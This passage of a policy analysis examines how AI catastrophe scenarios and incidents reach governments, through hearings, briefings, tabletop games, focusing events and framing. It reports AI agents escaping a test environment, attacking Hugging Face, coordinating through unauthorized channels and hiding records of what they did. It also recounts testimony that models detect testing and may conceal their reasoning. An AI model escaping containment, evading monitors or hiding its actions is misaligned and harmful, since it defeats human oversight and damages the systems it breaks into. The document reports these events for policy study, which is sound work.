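Vance didn't dismiss the idea of a pause, even though Washington had treated new technologies as a contest with China for more than a decade. He asked whether China would stop too, which also worries the committee in *AI 2027*. Supporters of a pause could still find his concern about China discouraging, since an official who sees pausing mainly as a way of losing to China will probably never choose it.

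The interview is the weakest kind of evidence that *AI 2027* influenced Vance. Most of the dangers he brought up himself were not the scenario's main ones, and Douthat raised the possibility of AI getting out of control. Vance did sound more worried in Rome than he had three months earlier, when he told a summit in Paris that he was there to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. *AI 2027* may have contributed to that, but so may the setting, since he had just talked with the Pope about technology's effect on young people.

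A popular podcast reaches voters as well as officials, but mostly conveys a general sense of danger. In his introduction, Douthat told listeners that "some kind of machine god" might arrive by 2027, but not how likely Kokotajlo thought this was. Specialist programmes have smaller audiences but can go into more detail. On a podcast from Lawfare, a site about national security law, Kokotajlo said that even people who expect to muddle through should game out their plans, because they should be able to describe what muddling through would look like.

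### Stories, facts and 7,300 emails

The political scientists Michael Jones and Mark McBeth proposed the narrative policy framework in 2010. It offers a way to test the idea behind *AI 2027* that a story would hold readers better than an argument. The framework assumes that people understand the world largely through stories, and that stories therefore affect their views on policy.

In this framework a policy narrative has four parts. The setting is whatever the characters must take as given, such as laws, geography and accepted facts. The characters include victims, villains and heroes. The plot connects them over time, often by showing who caused the problem, and the moral is usually a policy that would solve it. Because the same parts appear in stories about different issues, researchers can count them in documents or change them in an experiment and see how people respond.

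*AI 2027* is written as a story, but Kokotajlo and his colleagues declined to recommend a policy, so readers had to decide for themselves what governments should do. A reader who already feared China could conclude that the United States should develop AI faster.

*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) tested whether stories win legislators' attention. In late 2021, Daniel Schiff, who also analysed the 63 federal AI documents, and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff worked with a non-partisan AI think tank to email all roughly 7,300 state legislators in the United States. Each office was randomly assigned one of six messages, which came with an invitation to a webinar on AI for state legislators that December.

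The six messages combined three approaches with two ways of framing the issue:

- Narrative: a story, for example about growing competition between the United States and China, or about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software.
- Expert information: neutral facts about AI, with a fact sheet.
- Control: basic background on the think tank, with a link to its website.

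Each of these had two versions, one emphasizing technological competition and the other ethics. Schiff and Schiff counted an office as engaged if someone there clicked through to the further material, signed up for the webinar, or attended it. They had registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards.

Narratives raised engagement by 34 percent over the control emails, and expert information raised it by 28 percent. The difference is too small to show that narratives work better, and Schiff and Schiff conclude only that they work as well as expert information. Both percentages are relative to the control group's rate, so if 5 percent of the control offices had engaged, a 34 percent rise would have brought the figure to 6.7 percent.

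Schiff and Schiff found that legislators in both parties engaged with ethical messages as much as with economic ones. The result surprised the researchers because so much policy discussion at the time presented AI as a tool of innovation.

More professional legislatures, which have longer sessions, better pay and more staff, engaged more with both stories and facts. So did offices in states with less experience of AI policy. Schiff and Schiff see a dilemma for anyone who wants to inform legislators cheaply, because the legislatures with the fewest resources probably need the information most but respond least. The researchers could not assign professionalism or experience at random, so other differences between the states may explain these two results.

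The experiment is of limited use to forecasters because its stories concerned a real arrest and a real rivalry, and its emails went out a year before ChatGPT appeared. Nobody knows whether a story in which AI kills almost everyone would have done as well, or whether offices would have dismissed it as the work of a crank.

Clicking a link takes more effort than opening an email, but neither puts a subject on the governmental agenda. The person who clicked may have been an aide who read briefly and never mentioned it to the legislator. Serious attention would mean something such as asking staff to draft a bill or holding a committee hearing. Schiff and Schiff did not measure anything that happened after the webinar.

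Their study, unlike the Vance interview, includes a comparison with similar people who did not get the message. That makes it strong evidence of cause and effect, but the effect is small.

### Briefings

Adam Zelizer, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, tested whether briefing legislators made them more likely to cosponsor bills. In 2015 he worked as an unpaid intern for a group of legislators in a Southern state who were interested in veterans' affairs. He prepared briefings on 16 real bills and met about 75 legislators, giving each a page of research and about 15 minutes of discussion on four bills he had picked at random. He told Grossmann (2022), in *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise*, that roughly one extra legislator cosponsored a bill for every 20 he briefed.

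Zelizer returned the next year to find out whether the information spread. Legislators in this state shared offices in pairs, and their assistants sat together in one room and talked all day. Zelizer had a small desk there and came to think that the assistants knew more than anyone about what was going on. He estimated that a briefing affected a legislator's office mate about 60 percent as much as the legislator who received it, or one more cosponsor for every 33 office mates.

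Christian Fong found a similar pattern in the US Congress. When a member joins a committee mid-session, the colleagues who usually cosponsor that member's bills vote with the newcomer about four more times that session on the committee's subjects. They already voted together 73 percent of the time, so four votes is a fair share of those on which they would otherwise have disagreed. A forecaster who can brief only one person should probably choose a committee member whom others trust, or that member's assistant.

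But these results may not carry over to AI. Veterans' bills are obscure and rarely divide the parties, and Zelizer expects briefings to spread much less on contested issues, where legislators already know more. He also briefed legislators on bills they could cosponsor the same day, while a legislator convinced by a forecast alone may have no bill to cosponsor. Even when a bill gains support, it may not pass. One bill in his briefings would have stopped students training as military officers from losing part of a state scholarship. It would have helped both students and the military, but it failed because the state would have had to find perhaps half a million dollars.

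Officials also seem willing to accept expert findings that they dislike. For *Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?* (2021), Nathan Lee surveyed state and local policymakers across the United States and showed them established findings on three policy debates. Some findings suited Republicans and others suited Democrats, but the policymakers moved towards the evidence in either case. They only had to change a survey answer, though, whereas Zelizer's legislators had to put their names to a bill. Lee also used findings that experts had settled, while AI forecasters still disagree by years or decades.

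A briefing reaches few people, but they are often the ones who draft and schedule legislation, and they can ask questions. The main drawback is that the forecast has to be shortened. *AI 2027* runs to dozens of pages, and someone reducing it to one page will probably keep the conclusion and drop the reasons for doubting it.

### Hearings

A hearing puts a forecast on the public record and lets legislators question the forecaster. On 30 September 2026, Kokotajlo gave a five-minute statement to the Senate Subcommittee on Disaster Management, District of Columbia, and Census, chaired by Republican Josh Hawley. He guessed that there was a 50 percent chance of AI research being automated by the end of 2028 and made several claims about what would follow.

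He said that Anthropic and OpenAI were racing towards superintelligence and planned to reach it by automating their own research. AI already wrote almost all the code at such companies. About a thousand AI agents had recently attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although they knew this was outside their assigned tasks. Companies that automated their research would have groups of agents hundreds of times that size, and the humans in charge, like a board of directors, would rely on the AI's own explanations of what it was doing.

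Kokotajlo also argued that it was becoming harder to notice when an AI has the wrong goals. AI systems increasingly recognize when they are being tested, so good behaviour in a test will soon reveal little about how they behave elsewhere. Researchers have been able to follow much of a model's thinking by reading the reasoning it writes out, but he expected that to end. Systems that are very good at hacking might also hide evidence of what they had done.

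He asked for much more openness from AI companies. METR had been able to investigate only one of several incidents at OpenAI, and was allowed only six days on the premises. He compared this to investigating a death at Jurassic Park without being allowed to ask about the other escaped dinosaurs. He also wanted the government to make companies move computing power away from automating AI research. He cited estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic each spent about half of their computing power on AI research and development, and gave 10 percent as an example of a lower share. The rest could go to safety research, useful products and lower prices.

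So the senators heard a forecast and a proposal, but no story, and Kokotajlo had no time to describe futures in which he turns out to be wrong. He also did not mention China in his opening statement. Vance had given China as his reason for doubting that America could pause, and critics could raise the same objection to a large cut in research computing.

The hearing doesn't show that *AI 2027* put the subject on the Senate subcommittee's agenda. The attack on Hugging Face that summer would have given senators a reason to hold a hearing even if nobody had written a scenario. Legislators also bring their own solutions. According to a viewer who watched the whole two-hour hearing, Hawley stressed making AI companies legally liable for harm, which Kokotajlo considered necessary but not enough.

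A later bill limiting the share of computing power that a company may use for AI research would be fairly good evidence of Kokotajlo's influence, but a bill that only requires more transparency would not.

### Tabletop exercises

In a tabletop exercise, officials or other players have to make the decisions themselves. *Intelligence Rising*, which researchers in Oxford and Cambridge began developing in 2018, usually has four teams, which play the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies. On each turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions and decides which AI research to pursue, without knowing what the others have chosen. A facilitator then works out what happens, sometimes by rolling dice.

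*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes what three facilitators saw in 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024. Companies usually moved faster than governments could respond. Players in government roles struggled to think of inventive regulations and mostly reacted to existing problems. Sometimes they took strong action on safety early and then lost interest. AI decided an American presidential election in only a few games, and only near the end.

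Players rarely agreed to slow down, and when they did, someone often broke the agreement. In quite a few games, the side losing the race attacked the leader. Negotiations in the final turns usually failed because the players had run out of time. The best results came when teams recognized the danger early, built trust over several years and agreed on a treaty with strict verification. Even then, a dice roll typically decided whether the most advanced AI was safe.

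The designers built some of these results into the game. Gruetzemacher and colleagues explain that they made companies race ahead unless governments took the initiative, so we learn little from the fact that companies did. The three facilitators also helped design the game, judged the players' moves and co-wrote the paper. Written records exist for only 17 of the 43 games. The broken agreements are more informative, because players chose whether to cheat. But a player in a game that ends after a few hours has less to lose from cheating than a government does.

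Readers of *AI 2027* can blame the fictional committee for continuing to race, while people who have just made the same choice in a game may find it harder to feel superior. This is the method's main attraction, but the games reach very few people. Most had 8 to 12 players. Five larger ones were held at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members already worry about AI. The 43 games probably had fewer than 800 players in total.

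Few of those players seem to have been officials. Gruetzemacher and colleagues list AI companies, insurers, think tanks, universities and student groups among the games' organizers, but no government body, though they class three games as "other". The paper is useful for seeing how people behave in an imaginary AI race, but it is weak evidence that forecasts reach government, since it doesn't include even a remark from an official.

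Governments take part in similar exercises. Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, co-hosted a workshop on AI and national security with the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a think tank. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, summarizes the workshop.

### Scenarios that governments write

In Britain, the Government Office for Science (GO-Science) writes AI scenarios itself. It drew up its first set in 2023 with the help of more than 70 experts. They chose five major uncertainties, such as how capable AI would become and whether countries would cooperate, and defined two extremes for each. This gave 32 combinations, which they cut to 13 by removing those that made no sense. The experts then voted for the final five scenarios.

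GO-Science did not publish that set until April 2025, when much of it already needed updating. GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030*, published in June 2026, contains five new scenarios, which the office developed with the AI Security Institute and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

| Scenario | What AI can do by 2030 | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Outperform people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Less disruption than expected; most harms contained |
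| Open Frontier | Outperform people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Considerable job losses; many harms hard to contain |
| Augmented Growth | Match most people at most cognitive tasks | Labour markets adapt and the economy booms |
| Transformation Economy | Match most people at most cognitive tasks | Widespread job losses; most profits go abroad |
| Take-Off | Outperform experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | AI with the wrong goals poses severe risks, and competition pushes safety aside |

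The scenarios are meant for testing policies. A team planning a retraining scheme, for example, could ask whether it would still work in Transformation Economy, where AI has replaced many of the jobs people might retrain for. GO-Science also wants all departments to use the scenarios as a shared baseline, so that one department does not plan for slow progress while another plans for rapid change.

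Think tanks offer policymakers the same kind of tool. *The future of AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), describes five scenarios, each with two endings. In one scenario, AI progress stalls, and freely available models either spread the benefits widely or set off a wave of cyberattacks. But a think tank must first persuade officials to read its work, whereas GO-Science can offer departments briefings and workshops from inside government.

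GO-Science's official scenarios don't include probabilities, so they don help a department that can prepare for only one future choose between Slow Burn and Take-Off. They also leave out any action by the British government, because they are supposed to help officials compare policies. That makes sense for a planning tool, but it means that, unlike *AI 2040*, the scenarios cannot recommend anything.

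Outside research also reaches officials as evidence. GO-Science cites METR's estimate that, by February 2026, leading models could complete about half of software tasks that take 12 hours. It cautions that this does not mean AI can work as independently in other fields, but people often leave out that caution when they repeat the figure.

GO-Science's scenarios show that catastrophic risk has reached the British government's agenda. GO-Science warns that without government intervention AI could cause serious and "potentially even existential" harms, and it shares outside forecasters' concerns about racing and loss of control. This is somewhat stronger evidence of influence than Vance's remark, but these ideas had been circulating for years. GO-Science also wrote its first scenarios two years before *AI 2027* came out, so British officials could clearly think about such futures without it.

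It is harder to tell whether the scenarios have changed any policy. GO-Science reports that departments have used the first set widely, but it is assessing its own work, and a team can test a policy in a workshop without changing it. Stronger evidence would be departmental records showing that officials tested a policy against Take-Off, found that it would fail and rewrote it.

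## How events turn a predicted danger into a recognized problem

A government can receive a scenario of AI catastrophe and still treat the danger as what Kingdon called a condition, like bad weather or an untreatable illness. A condition becomes a problem when people decide that they should do something about it, which can happen even if the facts stay the same. Wheelchair users in American cities had always struggled to board buses, but officials saw the matter differently once campaigners described it as a question of civil rights.

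In September 2026, President Trump still did not see human extinction from AI as a problem. When a reporter asked whether it concerned him, he said no, and that he worried about what would happen if America failed to "win AI" (Sanger and Volz, *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers*).

### Indicators, feedback and focusing events

Kingdon thought that three things could turn a condition into a problem. DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021), in *During Disaster*, define them as follows:

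- Indicators are statistics and other measures that show how a problem is changing, such as case counts in an epidemic.
- Feedback is what officials learn from existing government programmes, for example through evaluations.
- A focusing event is a crisis or disaster that calls attention to a problem. Kingdon also counted a symbol that catches on, or a policymaker's personal experience.

Feedback has mattered least for AI because there has been so little policy to learn from. One exception came in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department put export controls on two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after learning that Amazon researchers could get around Fable 5's safeguards. The controls applied only to foreigners, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. The department lifted the controls later that month, according to Roll Call's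 *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Two members of Congress cited the episode in July to show how capable the models were, although officials could instead have concluded that export law is a clumsy way to deal with an unsafe model.

Feedback also requires someone to publish what a programme does. The White House set up a voluntary review of new AI models that summer but did not release the details. More than two dozen advocates from the left and the right wrote to ask for them, as LaCasse notes in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*.

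Kingdon's idea of a focusing event was too loose to test, since almost anything that drew attention could count. Thomas Birkland, a political scientist, narrowed it in the 1990s while studying earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. Under his criteria, the event must be sudden and relatively rare, and it must do harm or reveal the possibility of future harm. The harm must fall, or threaten to fall, on a definable place or community. Policymakers and the public must also learn of the event at virtually the same time. In *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (2019), Birkland adds that the main participants can't have planned the event for their own advantage, which rules out a protest rally.

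Birkland calls events that meet these criteria "potential" focusing events, because nobody can tell until afterwards how much attention one will draw. The criteria also leave out some things that draw enormous attention. COVID-19 took over the agenda of Congress, but DeLeo and colleagues conclude that it was not a focusing event in this sense, because experts had expected a pandemic, it did not arrive suddenly, and it was not confined to one place.

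### A harm that has not happened

After the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in 1989, television viewers across the country saw wildlife covered in oil. Advocates of action on AI catastrophe have no such pictures because the harm they fear has not happened. In the worst case, nobody would be left to pass a law in response. Nuclear war is the nearest comparison, but the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had already shown what one bomb could do to a city.

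Sanger and Volz recall that after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Vice President Dick Cheney argued that even a 1 percent chance of terrorists getting a nuclear weapon required action. Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI follow human goals, puts the chance of AI causing mass extinction within a decade above 10 percent. Hubinger's estimate is higher and the disaster would be far worse, but he could offer only his own judgment, while Cheney spoke after an attack that had killed almost 3,000 people.

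Advocates have to rely on indicators, near misses and insiders' testimony, all of which are open to dispute. A near miss may show that disaster is close or that the damage could be contained, and the value of testimony depends on the witness's judgment.

British officials cite indicators of what AI can do. GO-Science, for example, used METR's estimate of how long a software task AI can complete. American lawmakers in the summer of 2026 mostly cited other numbers. Senator Josh Hawley cited an investigator's count of the AI agents that had taken part in an attack, and Senator Bernie Sanders cited a poll showing support for banning superintelligence. Senator Ted Cruz recalled Elon Musk once telling him that AI had a 10 to 20 percent chance of destroying humanity, according to International Business Times' *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction*.

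A senator knows roughly what a rise in unemployment from 4 to 8 percent means for voters, but nobody can say how much closer a catastrophe is when the length of task that AI can complete doubles. A score on a coding test is also weak evidence of whether an AI will obey its instructions.

Incident counts may prove more useful. DeLeo and colleagues point out that indicators and focusing events are not sharply distinct. In the 2009 swine flu pandemic and the 2014 Ebola epidemic, case numbers rose so fast that they affected officials much as a sudden disaster does. Nobody keeps a comparable official count of AI agents that break out of their test environments. However, House Democratic committee leaders have asked five AI companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them, according to The National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules*. If the companies comply,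 their reports will give Congress the start of such a count.

### From July to September 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. The AI agents in the test escaped the environment meant to contain them, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face announced in mid-July that an autonomous agent had attacked it. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its own models, including one not yet released, were responsible, as Nairametrics' *AI Kill Switch* (2026) recounts.

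Two days later Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House of Representatives. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a dangerous AI system. Their announcement mentioned the OpenAI incident, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An ‘AI Kill Switch’*.

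About a week after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic announced that its models had also got into real computer systems during tests. Meta later reported a breach. On 26 August METR published an independent assessment of the Hugging Face attack that made the incident look much bigger. More than 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. Some had also hidden records of what they had done, though METR found this only on a small scale. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the industry to slow down and the government to step in. They modelled it on Albert Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt about nuclear weapons.

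On 8 September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He was 27, had worked on training new models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and was almost unknown even among AI safety campaigners. He wrote on X that both companies were "gambling with our lives" and that people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About Dangers of AI Development* (2026). Hubinger and another Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, publicly agreed with him about the danger.

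Congress reacted the next day. Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* lists much of what members did on 9 September:

- Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, proposed a special session of Congress on AI.
- Ro Khanna, a Democrat, called for a new federal agency like those that regulate nuclear power and aviation.
- Sanders invited colleagues to a private briefing on AI risks.
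- Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, called for urgent talks with China on testing and safeguards.
- Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, each wrote to OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack, and Hawley opened an investigation.

By 11 September dozens of members, most of them Democrats, had called for action. The people who control the timetable were less enthusiastic. Solender reported that the House had four working days left before the November election, and that Speaker Mike Johnson planned to use some of them for a bill on data centres. On 13 September Johnson warned that holding an emergency session to regulate AI would cause the United States to lose the race with China. The Senate's Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, asked for a classified briefing the following day.

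*AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders to hold a vote on their own AI bill. But by 16 September, the window for Congress to act before the election was "essentially shut", according to *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026). AI catastrophe had reached the governmental agenda but not the decision agenda, since neither chamber had scheduled a vote on it.

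### Which of these was a focusing event

The Hugging Face attack meets most of Birkland's criteria, and Coxon's resignation fails most of them.

| Criterion | Hugging Face attack | Coxon's resignation |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden | Yes, although the agents had used unauthorized message boards since May | Yes |
| Rare | Yes in July, less so once other companies reported breaches | No, other researchers had left with warnings |
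| Does harm or reveals possible harm | Yes, though people dispute what it reveals | Only through his testimony |
| Affects a definable place or group | Yes, Hugging Face and its users | No, he warned of harm to everyone |
| Officials and public learn together | Partly, since the scale emerged only on 26 August | Yes |
| Not planned for advantage | Yes | No, he chose when and how to speak |

On a strict reading, then, the focusing event drew a much smaller response than something that wasn't a focusing event. Kingdon's looser definition fits this better because it includes symbols. He thought a symbol catches on when it expresses something people already sense vaguely. His example was the CAT scanner, an expensive machine that came to stand for the rising cost of American medicine. A young man giving up his shares in a company because he thinks its product may kill everyone could become a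 symbol in the same way. But Birkland has proposed dropping symbols from the definition, since advocates promote them all the time and researchers can't easily say when one "happened".

### Why the alarm came in September

Seven weeks passed between OpenAI's disclosure and Coxon's resignation. Such a long delay before the alarm suggests that the attack was not its only cause.

Congress's summer break may explain part of the delay, since members who are at home don't hold hearings. The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act* mentions that the break lasted until 14 September. But members were still on break when they issued their statements and proposals on 9 September, so they could have done the same in August. Lawmakers and aides from both parties told Sanger and Volz that until the week of the resignation, many members had thought about AI mainly in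 connection with unpopular data centres.

Hawley's investigation is the best evidence that the attack mattered. He wrote that "new, disturbing evidence" had prompted it, according to CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face hack by rogue AI agents*. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* adds that his six-page letter cited METR's assessment, then two weeks old. His staff probably did not write six pages with 16 detailed questions in the day after Coxon's post. But Hawley also used the new warnings about extinction to strengthen his case, as Kapko (2026) describes in *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*. The resignation may have affected when he sent the letter and what he added to it, even if his staff had started earlier.

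The resignation explains other developments much better. Senators Amy Klobuchar, Cruz and John Thune were negotiating a bipartisan safety bill, and people who knew about the talks said Coxon's resignation was a large part of the motivation, according to a report from the news site Semafor that LaCasse cites. Anonymous sources close to a negotiation have their own reasons to give a compelling account, but dozens of members of Congress changed their statements within about three days of his post, and nothing else that week explains the change as well.

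A resignation alone would probably not have been enough. Another safety researcher had left Anthropic earlier in 2026 to work on poetry, warning that the world was in danger, according to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*. Kokotajlo had left OpenAI two years earlier. Neither departure led to a comparable reaction in Congress. The attack alone led to one narrow bill with two sponsors, whereas dozens of members spoke up when there had been both an attack and a resignation.

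Most likely, Coxon's warning set off the alarm and the summer's incidents made people ready to believe the warning. Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* describes it as a match lit to a pile of worrying developments that had not caught the world's attention on their own. Research on ordinary disasters is consistent with this. DeLeo and colleagues cite Kristin O'Donovan's finding that a single event rarely creates an opportunity for new policy and that experience of several events is more likely to do so.

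September also differed from earlier months in other ways. OpenAI had told reporters the week before that its latest model amounted to artificial general intelligence, an election was eight weeks away, and Coxon's colleagues backed him in public. Nobody can say how much each contributed, because there is only one such alarm to study.

The earlier forecasts are the weakest explanation for the timing. *AI 2027* had been available for 17 months, so it can't explain why members of Congress became alarmed that week and not in May. Cruz had heard Musk's estimate of 10 to 20 percent the year before and remembered being shocked by it, but he brought it up on national television only after reading Coxon's posts.

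Forecasts may still have contributed indirectly. At school, Coxon read *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book about how AI could escape human control. He later noticed when Kokotajlo left OpenAI and began writing scenarios. When Coxon resigned, he told the *Wall Street Journal* that events were on track for "the most aggressive of these scenarios", in which things could be out of control by the end of 2027. He didn't say which scenarios he meant. *AI 2027* had little visible effect on most members of Congress, but if it was one of those scenarios, it may have influenced them through Coxon, a researcher they listened to for a week.

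### Spring 2023, when nothing had gone wrong

Governments had already paid attention to the risk of an AI catastrophe once, though no accident had prompted them to. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by one widely repeated estimate it had 100 million monthly users by January. The Future of Life Institute's pause letter followed in March 2023. In May, Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, left Google to speak freely about the risks. At the end of that month, the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.

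Officials responded quickly. A Senate subcommittee led by Blumenthal and Hawley questioned Sam Altman in May, and in June the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced a global summit on AI safety. Nobody had suffered the harm described in the sentence. The spread of ChatGPT also fails Birkland's test, since it was neither a disaster nor confined to one place.

Kingdon's third kind of focusing event, personal experience, fits better. A minister could try ChatGPT at home and watch it write a passable speech. Someone astonished by what it can do may be more willing to believe that a later version could be dangerous, as some of the most respected people in AI warned in 2023.

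So an accident isn't necessary for attention, which weakens any claim that Congress wouldn't have listened without the Hugging Face attack. Still, ChatGPT could astonish people only once, and by 2026 officials had heard warnings of extinction for three years and nobody had died. An attack by hundreds of AI agents was new evidence, while many officials might have seen another open letter on its own as a repeat of earlier warnings.

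After the excitement of 2023, a group of senators led by Schumer published a report recommending that the government spend at least $32 billion over three years on developing AI and making it safer. Congress did little in response, according to Business Standard's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026).

### Who decides what an incident means

Scenario writers sometimes hope that their work will help officials understand events as they happen. In *AI 2027*, staff discover that an AI is sabotaging their research. If AI agents were found hiding records of their actions, someone who had read the scenario might recognize an early stage of what it describes, while others might see a computer security failure.

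The July attack was a fair test of this idea, and the results are not encouraging. *AI 2027* had been out for 15 months, and the vice president had said he'd read it. Yet most members of Congress did not publicly treat the attack as an early sign of catastrophe until Coxon and his colleagues told them in September that it could be one. A better test would compare officials who had read a scenario before July with those who had not, but no such comparison seems to exist.

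People with different interests drew different lessons from the same event. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, whose company hosts freely available AI models, said it proved that safety needs openness and broad access to AI. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, said that the system had done what it was told to do, and that a government kill switch wasn't necessarily the right response. Both remarks appear in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch' Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026). Hawley blamed OpenAI for letting its tests continue. Coxon was fairly hopeful. Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* reports that, in the posts announcing his resignation, he called the attack a warning shot that had made agreements between American companies to control the pace more feasible.

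The opposite reading is that people choose their story first and fit incidents to it. Birkland has moved towards this view. He once thought that disasters taught officials about the real problem, but now calls that account "at best incomplete". In his revised account, a large event becomes a symbol, and each side gives it whatever meaning suits its goals. Advocates of change say that their proposal would have prevented the disaster or reduced the damage. Their opponents try to delay action until the shock wears off and people start to consider the drawbacks of acting. Johnson's advice not to panic, and to meet with AI executives first, would have caused such a delay, whatever his reasons for giving it.

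The AI Kill Switch Act supports this reading. It defines reportable incidents as only those that occur outside structured testing, and it covers only systems that companies offer to others, but the attack on Hugging Face began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026). A bill written in response to that attack would presumably have covered it. Lieu and Moran introduced theirs two days after OpenAI's disclosure, but the idea was much older. In 2024, the California legislature passed a bill with a kill-switch requirement, which the governor vetoed. Lieu more or less admitted that the idea came first when he called Coxon's post "exhibit number 739" for his bill.

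Coxon had warned that companies would lose control of AI that improves itself, but Klobuchar's Senate bill, which reportedly owed much to him, addressed nuclear and biological threats that AI might enable.

The proposals may still be good and their sponsors sincere. A homeowner who has wanted a smoke alarm for years may finally buy one after a fire next door, even if the alarm wouldn't have caught that fire. Not everyone repeated an old position, either. Cruz, who had little reason to help Democrats regulate the industry, called the danger "scary stuff" and said he hoped to gain support for Klobuchar's bill. The general idea that AI might escape human control had clearly prepared some members to take the attack seriously, but there is much less evidence that any particular scenario did.

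### Whether the attention will last

In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), the economist Anthony Downs gave a reason to expect the alarm to fade. He described a cycle in which experts worry about a problem for years while the public ignores it. The public then goes through "alarmed discovery", usually after a dramatic event, and feels very confident that society can solve the problem. People gradually realize what a solution would cost and who would have to give something up. They grow discouraged or bored, another issue takes over, and the old one regains attention only now and then. Any agencies or programmes created during the enthusiasm may continue, though, so attention often settles at a higher level than before.

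Downs thought the cycle was most likely when most people don't suffer from the problem themselves, when its causes benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and when the subject is not exciting enough to hold an audience. The risk of losing control of AI fits the first two conditions, because nobody suffers from it yet and both AI companies and their customers benefit from better models. It fits the third less clearly. Human extinction is a dramatic subject, but warnings about it lose some of their drama when people hear them every week and go on with their lives.

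The record to early December is mixed. The AI Kill Switch Act was still in committee in late November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) reports that some incoming Democratic committee leaders were lobbying against a special committee on AI because it would take subjects away from their own committees. This opposition looks like Downs's third stage, in which people realize what they would have to give up to solve the problem.

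Other evidence suggests that attention had lasted at least a few months. Members of Congress were promising to investigate AI companies in the new year. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites a November exit poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Because the question combined AI with data centres, the figure may include people who voted over their electricity bills and had never heard of Coxon.

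Three months is also too short a time to judge. Birkland, unlike Downs, thinks an event can lead to lasting change, and in his studies he looked for effects over the two years after an event. Congress had argued about oil spills for years before the Exxon Valdez ran aground in March 1989, and the Oil Pollution Act became law 17 months later, in August 1990. Seventeen months after OpenAI's disclosure will be December 2027.

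## How the framing of AI risk decides what governments do about it

Officials who agree that advanced AI is dangerous can still want opposite policies, depending on what kind of danger they think it is. Those who see it as a weapon that China might build first will want American companies to move faster, while those who see it as something nobody can control will want everyone to slow down. Political scientists call such a way of describing an issue a frame.

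### What a frame is

Schiff (2024) explains in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* that a frame simplifies a many-sided issue by stressing some parts and leaving out others. The communication scholar Robert Entman wrote in 1993 that people use frames to define a problem, name its cause, pass moral judgment and suggest a remedy.

The attack on Hugging Face shows how a frame differs from a fact and from a proposal. The statement that about 700 AI agents joined the attack is a factual claim, which anyone can check against METR's evidence. The AI Kill Switch Act is a proposal, which Congress can pass or reject. A frame is a way of describing the attack, and people who accept the same facts can frame it differently. Describing it as AI escaping human control gives a reason to limit what any company may build, while describing it as carelessness by OpenAI gives a reason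 to make that one company pay damages.

A frame can depend on a false factual claim, even though the frame itself isn't true or false in the same way. In the 1960 presidential campaign, John F. Kennedy described the nuclear contest as a race in which the Soviet Union had pulled ahead. By late 1961 American satellites had found only a handful of Soviet long-range missiles, fewer than the United States had.

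The main frames for AI risk give the job to different people.

| Frame | The problem | Who should act | Typical proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction and loss of control | People may become unable to correct or stop AI | Governments together, with technical experts | Limits on training, a pause, a treaty |
| Rivalry with China | An adversary may get the most capable AI first | The president, the military and leading companies | Export controls, faster building, tighter security |
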